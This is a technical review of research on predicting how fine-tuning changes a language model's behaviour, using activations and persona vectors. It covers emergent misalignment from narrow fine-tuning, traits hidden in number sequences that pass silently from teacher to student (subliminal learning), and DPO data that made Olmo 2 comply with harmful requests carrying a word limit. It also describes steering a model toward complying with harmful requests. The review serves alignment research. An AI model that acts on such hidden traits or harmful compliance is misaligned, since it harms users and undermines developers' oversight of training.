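Liu and colleagues' work on grouping values comes closest to directly testing whether one model's activations can stand in for another's. They computed persona vectors in Olmo-3.1-32B-SFT for 266 values that Anthropic had observed in Claude's conversations with users, and clustered them into four categories. The categories concern support for users' relationships and emotional growth, careful reasoning and good work, the welfare of society and third parties, and honesty and professional conduct.

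They then sorted the 49 values from the training experiments by the same method and tested whether values in the same category had similar side effects. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the grouping beats random groups of the same sizes. None of the runs started from Olmo-3.1-32B-SFT, so by the strictest standard all its activations come from the wrong model.

The taxonomy built from an Olmo model scored between 2.12 and 2.31 on the four sets of Olmo runs and between 1.51 and 3.02 on the four sets of Qwen runs. It averaged 2.2 on both, so it fits Qwen's side effects as well as Olmo's. With all eight sets pooled, it scored 2.61, compared with 0.95 for a taxonomy that clusters text embeddings and 1.62 for one in which a language model assigns values to 16 predefined categories.

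This is good evidence that activations from another model carry information about training, but it's coarse, because four categories leave out almost everything needed to rank individual side effects. Liu and colleagues also don't report how a taxonomy built from Qwen's own vectors scores on Qwen's runs, which would show whether using another model's vectors lowered the score.

The researchers built a second taxonomy from the value-neutral version of Qwen-3-8B and compared its categories with Olmo's. The cosine similarities between pairs of the 266 values correlate at 0.82 across the two models. The categories agree much less, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means identical groups. Small differences in cosine similarity can put a value near a category boundary into a different category. A developer can therefore use another model's representations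 more safely for a ranking than for deciding which category a value belongs to.

### Predicting misaligned answers from the questions

Zhang and colleagues compared the activations of a pre-trained model and its instruction-tuned descendant on a different task, predicting which questions a model would answer harmfully after narrow fine-tuning. They used three setups, all with 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen-2.5 family:

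- Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on risky financial advice and tested on 1,414 general user questions.
- Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the same financial advice and tested on 320 questions about harmful topics.
- The same Coder model, fine-tuned on insecure code and tested on the same 320 questions.

Each fine-tuned model answered every question 50 or 100 times, and a judge scored the answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). The goal is to predict a question's average score.

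For the predictors, Zhang and colleagues ran each question through a model that had not had the narrow fine-tuning, and recorded its activation $\mathbf{a}_i$ at the last layer. They used either the final token of the question or the mean over its tokens. They then drew 150 random directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ and computed

$$x_{ij}=(\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)^2$$

which measures how strongly question $i$ activates direction $j$, regardless of sign. No direction stands for any particular trait.

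A regression called the Lasso turns these 150 numbers into a predicted score. With $s_i$ for the actual score of question $i$, it chooses an intercept $b$ and weights $w_j$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(s_i-b-\sum_{j}w_jx_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

The second term penalises large weights and sets many to zero, which reduces the risk of fitting noise. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights on some questions and tested them on the rest. Their measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain.

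| Fine-tuning data and questions | Token used | Pre-trained model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, general | last | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Finance, general | mean | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Finance, harmful | last | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Finance, harmful | mean | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Code, harmful | last | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Code, harmful | mean | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Every result beat all 200 versions in which Zhang and colleagues shuffled the scores. The predictions were typically off by 16 to 21 points, whereas guessing the average score every time was off by 24 to 27.

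The instruction-tuned model is the starting model here, so its activations should predict better if the starting model is what matters. They do in four of the six rows before rounding, but the average advantage is only about 0.01 and the confidence intervals overlap in every row. The rows also aren't independent, because they come in pairs that share questions and scores. Comparing the two models' errors question by question would be a more sensitive test, because a question that is hard to predict from one model's activations is probably hard to predict from the other's.

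The near tie may arise partly because the activations mostly reflect the content of the question. Any competent model can represent whether a question invites a dangerous answer, and that probably predicts much of the score. An unrelated model, or even a text-embedding model, might then do as well, but Zhang and colleagues tested neither. They found that the pre-trained model's own harmlessness scores correlated with the fine-tuned model's at about 0.3 on these two sets of questions. That explains only about 9% of the variation, so the activations held more usable information than the pre-trained model's behaviour did.

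The regression is also less sensitive than a cosine forecast to differences in how the two models arrange the relevant information, because it learns new weights for each model.

The regression needs scores from the fine-tuned model, so a developer would have to train the model and test it on some questions to predict its behaviour on others. The activations also don't show which dataset the model trained on. They are identical in the two Coder setups, and only the regression's fitted weights reflect whether the model trained on finance or code.

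The experiment uses no model-written text, so the near tie is not evidence about whether a model should read its own responses. To test that, each model could answer every question before the fine-tuning, and each could then read both sets of answers. This would cover all four combinations of writer and reader, using fine-tuned models and scores that already exist.

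## Predictions made from the training data itself

A developer about to fine-tune a model usually has the dataset already. Liu and colleagues deliberately left it out of their main forecasts to show that generic elicitation text is enough, and real DPO pairs gave persona vectors no significant advantage. But their forecasts start from a value the developer intends to teach, and a model can also learn things from the dataset that nobody intended. Several methods look for these unintended effects by running the dataset through the starting model. The activations are mostly off-policy, because the model usually didn't write the examples, but they come from the model that will be fine-tuned.

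### A baseline from the model's own answers

Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, also proposed a forecast called projection difference. The developer runs each training response through the starting model and measures how far its mean activation lies along a persona vector. The model then writes its own response to the same prompt, and the developer measures that in the same way and subtracts. For $n$ prompts $x_i$ with training responses $y_i$ and the model's own responses $\tilde y_i$, the forecast is

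$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,\tilde y_i)\big)\cdot\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

where $a(x,y)$ is the starting model's mean activation over response $y$ to prompt $x$. Suppose a dataset's responses average 5 along the "evil" vector. If the model's own answers to those prompts average 3, the forecast is a shift of 2 towards evil. If they already average 5, the forecast is no shift at all, however evil the dataset looks.

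There is a good mathematical reason to put the zero there. If a model trains by SFT on responses sampled from its own distribution, the average gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weights $\theta$ is

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p(y\mid x)=0$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Training on a model's own unfiltered outputs therefore doesn't push it in any direction on average. A projection without the baseline would still predict a push whenever those outputs happen to lie far along the vector.

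The baseline matters most when datasets have different prompts. For example, one dataset might ask for villains' speeches, with an average projection of 5 for both the training responses and the model's own. Another might ask medical questions, with an average of 2 for the training responses and −1 for the model's own. The speeches rank as the greater danger by raw projection, but projection difference predicts no shift for the speeches and a shift of 3 for the medical answers. If both datasets had the same prompts, they would have the same baseline, and subtracting it would not change their order.

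Projection difference also makes the lopsided comparison from the earlier toy example, since one set of responses comes from another writer and the other from the model itself. Whether this distorts the forecast depends on the persona vector. Let the first coordinate be frankness and the second foreignness, and suppose the model's own answers lie at $(1,0)$ and a dataset of equally frank answers by another writer lies at $(1,3)$. Along the clean vector $(2,0)$ the difference is 0, which is correct for frankness. Along the contaminated vector $(2,3)$ it is 2.5, which wrongly implies that the model will become franker. A vector computed from two sets of responses by the same writer should mostly avoid this error.

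*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines projection difference differently, as the fine-tuned model's response activations minus the starting model's, projected onto the "evil" vector. In the earlier notation, this is the projection of $a_1(y_1)-a_0(y_0)$. It reflects changes in both the text and the weights, and it can't be computed before training.

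Su and colleagues used it to compare two kinds of training data for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One consisted of answers to health questions from GPT-5, which had been instructed to be malicious. The other contained wrong advice that expressed no particular character. The malicious data produced larger shifts along the vector and more evil answers after training. By Su and colleagues' own definition, this shows that two effects of training occur together, although they present it as evidence that shifts caused by the data can anticipate behaviour. They also refer to individual training instances that cause larger shifts, which would fit Chen and colleagues' version better, so the definition may just be loosely worded. Even then, comparing two such different kinds of data would be an easy test.

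### Predicting where the damage appears

Projection difference gives one number per trait for a whole dataset, so it can't predict which questions the fine-tuned model will answer badly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this depends on how close the starting model's activations on a question are to its activations on the training prompts.

They fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, in 12 combinations. For testing they took 822 real user prompts that another model, told to be evil, had managed to answer in an evil way. They ran the training prompts and the test prompts through each starting model and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. With $\mathbf{c}$ for the average over the training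 prompts and $\mathbf{h}$ for a test prompt, the distance is

$$1-\cos(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{c})$$

A judge scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil. Answers tended to be more evil when the test prompt was closer to the training prompts, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.73 between distance and score. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07, so the models hadn't simply always answered those prompts badly.

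The figure of −0.73 describes groups of prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of up to 20, and correlated the bins' average scores. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual answers. If the relationship is linear and everything else is independent noise, a correlation of 0.73 between bins of 20 corresponds to only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+20\,(1/0.73^2-1)}}\approx0.23$$

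between individual prompts. The true figure may be higher, since some of the scatter between bins could come from a curved relationship instead of noise. But the method is better at telling a developer which kinds of question to worry about than how the model will answer a particular one.

Li and colleagues also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each combination, which a developer could not identify before training. This choice probably exaggerates the result but doesn't create it, since their sweep found a negative correlation at many layers. The figure of −0.07 comes from the same settings, presumably including the layer with the strongest correlation for the fine-tuned model, so the choice also exaggerates the difference between the two correlations.

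Another explanation is that some questions, such as requests for advice, leave more room for an evil answer than others, such as requests to translate a sentence. Open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training prompts for the medical, financial and sports data, but not for insecure code. The four combinations with code are therefore the evidence least confounded by open-endedness. On all 2,000 prompts from which Li and colleagues had selected the 822, their correlations were between −0.64 and −0.86.

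The four starting models also answered the 2,000 prompts under an instruction to be evil, with no fine-tuning. Distance from the code prompts then had an average correlation of −0.08 with the scores, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that fine-tuning doesn't give a model a general evil persona. But the correlations ranged from −0.66 for Olmo to +0.69 for Gemma. For Olmo, distance predicted evil answers about as well under the instruction as after fine-tuning (−0.65), so in that model distance may partly reflect which questions tend to get evil answers, whether the cause is an instruction or fine-tuning.

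The last token of a prompt comes before any response, so the main result uses no model-written answers. A dataset with the same medical questions but sound answers would have exactly the same average $\mathbf{c}$ and the same distances. The method therefore indicates where a change in behaviour will be strongest, but the developer has to learn from the responses whether the change is for the worse. Projection difference indicates whether the change is for the worse but not where it will be strongest, so the two methods would work well together.

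Li and colleagues also tried activations averaged over response tokens. They describe running the starting model on the training and test prompts, which suggests that it wrote the responses itself, which would make the activations on-policy. Their appendix plots the results but gives no average correlation to compare with the −0.73, so it remains unclear whether including responses improves on using prompts alone.

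The appendix shows that the choice of distance can matter a great deal. For Gemma trained on insecure code, straight-line distance reversed the sign of the correlation. Gemma's activations are very long and point in nearly the same direction for every prompt, so straight-line distance mostly measured their length.

Li and colleagues also used response tokens in a harder test, where they paraphrased a question or added random tokens at the end without changing its meaning. These edits changed the fine-tuned models' answers a lot, but distance hardly predicted the changes, with correlations from −0.23 to +0.07. A direction that they fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts predicted the changes better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. However, like Zhang and colleagues' regression, this method requires results from the fine-tuned model.

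Fine-tuning can also cause harm on questions close to the training data even when every training example is acceptable. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models on answers that were appropriate in their context, such as choosing farm animals by sex for breeding. They then asked the models similar questions about people. The share of misaligned answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. It hardly changed on most unrelated questions.

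In the starting models, the test questions were nearly as similar to the training questions as the training questions were to one another. Bakman and colleagues tested whether this similarity caused misalignment by subtracting the test questions' average activation from the training questions' activations during fine-tuning. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings, although the models also fitted the training data somewhat less well. This makes the correlation Li and colleagues found more credible, because changing the similarity changed the outcome.

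Projection difference along a general "evil" vector would probably miss this kind of harm, because the breeding answers aren't evil and the starting model might give much the same advice. Bakman and colleagues conclude that it's hard to predict a model's alignment by inspecting the training data alone. A developer could still have gotten a warning from the prompts' activations, but only by thinking to include questions about people. The researchers also wrote their test questions to resemble the training questions, so the two match more closely than they would in most real datasets.

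### Injecting the average of a dataset

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) add activations to the model and observe what it does, rather than measuring activations along a chosen direction. They run each training example through the starting model and average the last-token activations over the dataset at every layer. They then steer the starting model with these averages, at a strength $\alpha$, while it answers test questions. They use the share of answers that show a behaviour to predict how often the fine-tuned model will show it. For Qwen3-14B and the panda data, this took 449 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 for the training.

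The main test used four datasets, each with a hidden preference. For example, a model told to love pandas wrote ordinary-looking responses. The researchers removed every example in which people or language models could spot the preference. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on each dataset and asked it to name its favourite animal, leader or place.

| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Forecast |
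|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are close. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but misses most of the rise, and the New York forecast has the wrong direction.

The way Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ makes even the good forecasts hard to assess. They tried values from 0 to 8 and, according to the main text, used "the best result" as the prediction. If "best" means closest to the fine-tuned model's behaviour, they needed to know that behaviour to make the forecast. Their appendix instead describes picking the largest $\alpha$ at which the model stays coherent while maximising the behaviour, which a developer could do before training. But setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves the model unchanged, so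 picking the highest rate can never produce a forecast below the starting rate. All four forecasts are above the starting rates, and always guessing an increase would have been right about the same three.

The comparison with ordinary data has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues report that their method predicted no change for datasets without a hidden preference. However, they count any predicted change below a threshold as no change, and they don't give the threshold, which varies between models and tasks.

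Training on the ordinary data also cut the model's preference for New York, from 75.8% to 0.8%, which helps explain the failure on New York. Most of the fall was therefore unrelated to the hidden preference, which may even have raised the rate slightly. The starting model's activations did contain a trace of the preference, but a larger effect of fine-tuning outweighed it. When Wang and colleagues converted the activations on 200 examples into predictions about words, "New York City" was more probable on the biased data than on ordinary data, and the gap grew as the text went on.

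Results at a fixed $\alpha$ are more convincing than those at a chosen $\alpha$. Using the average of just 32 Reagan examples, the researchers found a rate of 4.4% when they subtracted it, 9.4% with no change, 18.8% when they added it once and 21.4% when they added it twice. This pattern would be expected if the average contained a preference for Reagan. When they added it three times, the output broke down and the rate fell to 3.2%.

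The same check gives a less clear result for safety. Wang and colleagues also forecast how often the model would comply with attack prompts after training on harmless instructions. For a dataset that discussed safety topics, the unsafe rate was 40.75% with no change, 43.25% after adding the average and 46% after subtracting it. Because the rate rose in both cases, some of the forecast rise probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from the data. The result was more encouraging for a dataset with no safety topics, where adding the average raised the rate to 46.9% and subtracting it changed almost nothing.

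This method may break down so early because it subtracts no baseline. The average activation of a dataset includes everything its examples share with any other text. If this common part has length 10 and the preference has length 1, moving the model 3 units towards the preference also moves it 30 units along the common part. Subtracting the average over the model's own answers to the same prompts would remove most of the common part and allow a larger $\alpha$. Subtracting the average over ordinary data from the same writer would do the same and also remove the writer's style.

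### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Tang and colleagues measured the transfer of animal preferences from a teacher model to a student model through number sequences. This is an example of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Because the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student share a starting model, it is the clearest case where the identity of the model matters more than the content of the text.

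*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on activations. The teacher was an ordinary chat model, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a system prompt such as "You love cats." It wrote 10,000 number sequences, and the student, which was the same model without that prompt, was trained on them. The researchers computed one vector for how the system prompt shifts the starting model's activations and another for how training shifted the student's. The cosine similarity between the two rose steadily during training, but stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher. When the researchers removed the system-prompt vector from the teacher's activations as it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait.

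To forecast transfer, Blank and colleagues computed the teacher's vector for each of 16 animals, added it to the starting model, and measured how often the model then named that animal. In the Qwen model, this rate had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with how often the trained students named the animal. Steering could not make the model name four of the animals, and those four didn't transfer to the students either. The activations come from the starting model reading prompts with and without the instruction, so the forecaster needs to know the instruction, and forecasting is much harder for a developer who has only the numbers in the training data.

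They also ran an experiment with all four combinations of writer and reader, which Liu and colleagues' comparison lacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct each wrote text under prompts for ten traits. Each model then read both sets of text while the researchers steered it with its own vector for the trait. If $L_0$ is the model's average loss per token without steering and $L_1$ is the loss with it, the measure is

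$$\frac{L_0-L_1}{L_0}$$

which is positive if the vector makes the text easier to predict. The vectors helped most reliably when a model read text that it had written itself. Olmo's vectors made Qwen's number sequences harder to predict, and they had no effect on Qwen's ordinary text about the traits. Two Olmo models with different later training could use their vectors on each other's text.

So matching does matter for how well a vector explains text. This is different from how well it forecasts training, but the two are related because training lowers the same loss. Matching matters for number sequences because the trace of the trait depends on details of the model that wrote them, and only a close relative of that model has the same details. Frank or evasive answers reveal the trait through their meaning, which any competent model can represent, so the number-sequence result is a poor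 guide to Liu and colleagues' 66 values.

To extract a hidden trait from the text alone, a developer has to work backwards from many faint traces. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats this as a noisy inverse problem. Suppose the teacher is the starting model with a small vector $\Delta$ added to its activations, and let $\mathbf{g}$ be the average gradient of the log-probability of the teacher's text with respect to a vector added to the starting model. On the model's own text $\mathbf{g}$ would be zero, by the same argument as before. On the teacher's text it is approximately

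$$\mathbf{g}\approx F\,\Delta+\text{noise}$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each direction in activation space affects the model's predictions. The gradient therefore points mostly along the influential directions, whatever direction the teacher's vector has.

If $F$ multiplies one coordinate by 100 and leaves the other alone, a teacher's vector of $(1,1)$ gives a gradient of $(100,1)$, whose cosine with the teacher's vector is 0.71. Multiplying by the inverse of $F$ recovers $(1,1)$. However, if the gradient's second coordinate is too large by 1, which is about 1% of the gradient's length, that coordinate of the result doubles. A small error in the gradient can therefore dominate the outcome of training, which is why the student needs tens of thousands of examples. In the paper's single-step experiments, correcting for $F$ brought the recovered direction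 substantially closer to the teacher's. The gradient forecasts described earlier don't correct for $F$, and doing so might improve them.

Two runs from the same model on the same numbers can still have opposite outcomes, depending on the training method. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent failed to pass the trait on, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each weight's update, so the faint signal still has an effect. The trait also passed only when they trained a small set of added weights (LoRA), not when they trained all the weights. No measurement of the starting model reading the text would predict these differences.

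### Tracing a side effect of DPO

In DPO, every training example has a chosen and a rejected response, so the rejected one can replace the model's own answer as the baseline. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses this baseline to find which examples caused a known problem in the public training of Olmo 2 7B. Before DPO, the model refused harmful requests even when they included a formatting instruction, but after DPO it often complied with requests that included one, such as a 50-word limit.

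The researchers collected 150 such requests that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. They ran both answers to each request through the SFT version, from which DPO had started, and averaged the differences in activations to get a vector for the new behaviour. They then ran the accepted and rejected responses in all 378,000 training pairs through the same model and ranked the pairs by the cosine between each pair's difference in activations and the behaviour vector.

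Retraining showed that the highest-ranked pairs had contributed to the harmful answers. Removing the top 30,000 pairs lowered the rate of harmful answers to 120 other requests by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels in those pairs instead lowered it by 78%, but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset, and leaving out responses from the four that contributed most to the problem lowered the rate by 84%.

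A gradient-based method and a language model that judged each pair's toxicity both did worse at this size of intervention, though both were ahead when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Kowal and colleagues similarly found that simple measurements along a direction in activation space traced behaviour to training data about as well as classical influence functions, and more than ten times as fast.

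Goodfire's method takes half of the answers behind its behaviour vector from the finished model, so it can explain a side effect only after training. A forecasting version could have the SFT model write both answers, one under instructions to comply and one under instructions to refuse, and then rank the pairs along the resulting persona vector. But the developer would have to think of the behaviour in advance, and few people would think to test harmful requests with word limits.

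Other models wrote the training pairs in this experiment, but the starting model's activations on them still identified the pairs that mattered. So a developer can find out what a dataset contains without on-policy text, as long as the two responses in each pair differ in the relevant way.

### When the model's own answers change the forecast

The rejected response is a poor substitute for the model's own answer when the model would have written something better than both responses, as in the DPO dataset that made Sun and colleagues' model less safe. Suppose that, along a vector for safety, the preferred responses average 4, the rejected ones 2 and the model's own 6. Subtracting the rejected average from the preferred average gives +2, which predicts a safer model, while subtracting the model's own average gives −2, which correctly predicts a less safe one. A developer therefore needs the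 on-policy baseline most when training a model that already behaves better than its data.

The baseline adds much less when ranking examples within one dataset. Goodfire's ranking worked without it, and the distances that Li and colleagues used don't involve responses. The baseline also doesn't help predict harm that appears only in a different context, as with the breeding advice, or broad effects of fine-tuning that have little to do with the content, as with New York.

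Liu and colleagues' experiment could show how well the baseline predicts the effects of fine-tuning. Each starting model would be run on the SFT examples for value A, which Qwen-3.6-27B wrote, and the forecast for value B would be the average projection of the model's activations onto B's persona vector. Unlike a cosine between two vectors, this forecast can differ from the one for A after training on B, so the ceiling of 0.89 for symmetric forecasts wouldn't apply.

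One would then compute the forecast with no baseline, with the starting model's own answers to the same prompts as the baseline, and with neutral answers by Qwen-3.6-27B as the baseline. If the model's own answers gave the best forecast, the distance between the data and the model's current behaviour would matter most. If the neutral answers gave the best forecast, the difference in writing style between the two models would be distorting the comparison, and the developer would do better to take the baseline from whichever model wrote the data.

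## Steering with vectors taken from another model or another text

There is more evidence on whether borrowed vectors can steer a model than on whether they can forecast the effects of fine-tuning, because testing a forecast requires training models, while testing a steering vector requires only a few hundred generated answers. Steering is also a stricter test of a borrowed vector, because the result depends on the steered model's coordinates, whereas a cosine forecast does not depend on them.

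### Vectors from earlier in a model's training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B's pre-training. Pre-trained models need reworded prompts, so the team used the descriptions of Alex mentioned earlier and had the model complete sentences about what Alex would do. They then scaled each vector to a fixed fraction of the steered model's normal activation size (about half for most traits) and steered with it. A judge scored answers to 20 neutral questions from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the effect is the increase over the unsteered model's average score.

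The first usable vectors appeared after about 13 billion tokens, which the researchers put at 0.22% of pre-training. When used to steer the checkpoint they came from, these vectors raised its scores for evil by 9.7 points, sycophancy by 12.1 and impoliteness by 16.9. A usable vector for humour appeared slightly later. Random directions of the same size had little effect at the checkpoints where the researchers tested them.

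The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training. This is far above chance, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. Early vectors also still steer the finished instruction-tuned model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pre-training forms these directions and later training doesn't erase them.

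This is true on average, but the early vectors have only small effects on Instruct. The appendix also gives the effect of steering Instruct with its own vectors, which shows how much weaker the early vectors' effects are.

| Trait | Instruct's own vector | Vector from the end of pre-training | Earliest vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +19.4 | +11.3 | +0.1 |
| Sycophantic | +20.1 | +7.1 | +4.7 |
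| Impolite | +20.6 | +9.6 | +0.8 |
| Humorous | +8.6 | +1.2 | +0.2 |

Vectors from the end of pre-training also steered Instruct, but with only 13% to 58% of the effect of Instruct's own vectors. Earlier vectors did worse. No impoliteness vector from the first 40% of pre-training had a statistically significant effect, and neither did the earliest humour vector. The earliest evil vector had a significant effect, but only of a tenth of a point.

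The individual figures are noisy. When the researchers steered each pre-training checkpoint with its own sycophancy vector, the effect rose from 7 points to 42 between two consecutive sampled checkpoints. But each post-trained model's own vector beat the one from the end of pre-training in 11 of 12 cases. These cases covered four traits in each of three versions of Olmo (after SFT, after DPO and the final Instruct).

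The exception is impoliteness after SFT, where the model's own vector raised the score by 2.5 points and the pre-trained model's vector raised it by 20. SFT had taught the model to be polite, so it may have written poor examples of rudeness, and a borrowed vector could then be the better choice. However, for impoliteness the researchers used a different layer and a greater strength with the borrowed vectors, which could account for some of the difference.

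Both kinds of vector are on-policy, since the pre-trained model read its own text and Instruct presumably did too, so these results don't show that on-policy activations are better. The vectors differed in whether they came from the steered model, but also in the text they were taken from. The pre-trained model wrote about Alex in the third person, whereas Instruct was tested in its ordinary chat format. Moskvoretskii and colleagues don't specify how they prompted Instruct for its own vectors, but they suspect that extraction is easier in instruction-tuned models, which would favour those vectors regardless of the coordinates.

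Having each model read the other's text would separate these explanations. If Instruct's activations on the pre-trained model's text steered Instruct as well as its own vectors do, the coordinates would explain the pre-trained vectors' weaker steering; if they steered no better than the pre-trained vectors, the text would explain it. Instruction tuning left Gemma's main role directions nearly in place in the earlier result, which makes the text a serious candidate.

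The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model whose first available checkpoint is 1.4% of the way through pre-training. Vectors from the end of pre-training raised sycophancy in the instruction-tuned version by 29.8 points and impoliteness by 28.7, but evil by only 4.5. Here too, vectors from early checkpoints mostly had weaker effects. The researchers don't tabulate the effects of the instruction-tuned model's own vectors, so it is unclear how much weaker the transferred vectors are, if at all.

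### Vectors from unrelated models

In *Atlas-Alignment*, vectors computed in the steered model did best in most settings. Vectors translated from another model by a rotation scored an average of 5.6 points lower for how faithfully the output expressed the intended concept. The vectors from the steered model had two advantages, because they were already in that model's coordinates and the researchers computed them from labelled examples of each concept in that model.

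*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that steering vectors transfer between models within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families. The transfer depends on the two models having similarly oriented unembedding matrices, which turn final activations into token scores. Both results support taking a steering vector from the model to be steered when possible, but neither tests who should write the text used to compute it.

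### One model, different texts

To see how much the text matters by itself, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used only the final pre-trained Olmo and elicited evil from it with three kinds of text: the descriptions of Alex, dialogues that stopped just before Alex's turn, and short stories. They tested the vector from each kind on all three.

The average effects were similar, at 12.8 points for descriptions, 12.2 for stories and 9.9 for dialogues. But the three vectors pointed in quite different directions, with every pairwise cosine below 0.5. Many directions can evidently make a model sound evil, though the kind of evil differed. For example, steering with the dialogue vector produced more harm justified by ideals and very little sadism.

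In Apertus, each of the three vectors worked best on the kind of text it came from. But in Olmo, the story vector did better on dialogues than the dialogue vector did (25.5 points against 18.8). The ranking also depended on the judge. The dialogue vector had the highest average when the researchers used DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of GPT-4.1-mini to filter and score the Olmo responses.

The experiment also shows that other models and human editors can have a good deal of influence on text labeled "on-policy". Olmo wrote all the responses, but only after reading examples that other models had drafted and people had edited. GPT-5.1 drafted the example dialogues, and a Llama model modified not to refuse drafted the example stories.

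### Which token supplies the activation

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied which text and which tokens the activations came from. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of target behaviour: mentioning a given thing, adopting a style, refusing, and answering with nonsense. For each source, they tried the same ranges of layers and steering strengths and kept the best result. The table gives the average share of answers that showed the target behaviour and remained readable.

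| Text | Last token | Mean over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Answer only | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The best source of activations is a text that contains the instruction but no answer, so its last token comes just before the model would begin to respond. Ye and colleagues argue that steering works best with activations from this token because they represent what the model is about to do rather than what the text already contains.

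One test used tasks where preparing an answer is easy to separate from having written it, such as giving the antonym of "big". Once "small" has appeared, the model has no answer left to prepare. Activations from just before the answer steered far better than averages over text that included it. The separation is less sharp for styles, since a model in the middle of a cheerful answer is also preparing to continue cheerfully. This may be why averages over an instruction, question and answer still work fairly well for styles.

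Keeping the best result over many settings inflates the scores, but vectors taken from the instruction and question still beat those taken from the answer alone when the researchers chose the settings on separate questions. The experiment doesn't compare writers, but it shows that the choice of tokens can roughly double a vector's success, so any comparison of writers has to keep that choice fixed. A vector taken from the last token of the prompt doesn't depend on who wrote the response.

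### Familiar text is not self-written text

If a model's own text is useful because it is unsurprising to the model, other unsurprising text, such as its training data, might work equally well. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested training data as a source of vectors for refusal. They took the mean activation over requests that had received a refusal and subtracted the mean over requests that had received a helpful response. They then steered the model towards complying with harmful requests and towards refusing harmless ones. Their score is the share of requests whose outcome changed at one or more of the steering strengths tested, averaged over the two directions.

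Three of the seven datasets came from the public training mixture of Tülu-3-8B. Vectors from these three scored 0.957 on average in Tülu, compared with 0.891 for the other four. The three are apparently just better data for this purpose, because their advantage was even larger in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't known to have trained on any of the seven. One of the three, CoCoNot, allows a closer comparison, because Tülu's developers left some of its refusals out of training. The vector from the included refusals scored 0.924, and the one from the omitted refusals scored 0.928.

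When a model's training data is secret, a developer can only guess which examples were in it. Bodin and colleagues therefore ranked examples by scores designed to detect training data. One of these, Gap, compares each token of a response with the token the model would have preferred. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\max_{w}\log p(w\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

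where $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$ and $w$ ranges over all possible tokens. Gap is zero if every token is the model's first choice and negative otherwise. Another score, Min-K%++, looks at the 20% of tokens that are least likely relative to the model's other options.

The researchers built vectors from the 128 refusals and 128 helpful responses that ranked highest, and from the same numbers that ranked lowest.

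| Examples | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Highest by Gap | 0.979 | 0.885 |
| Lowest by Gap | 0.973 | 0.937 |
| Highest by Min-K%++ | 0.974 | 0.489 |
| Lowest by Min-K%++ | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| Random, average of 10 draws | 0.966 | 0.943 |

In Tülu, the choice hardly matters, partly because the response to nearly every request changes at some steering strength, which leaves little room for improvement. In Llama, the highest-ranked examples did worse than the lowest-ranked ones on both scores.

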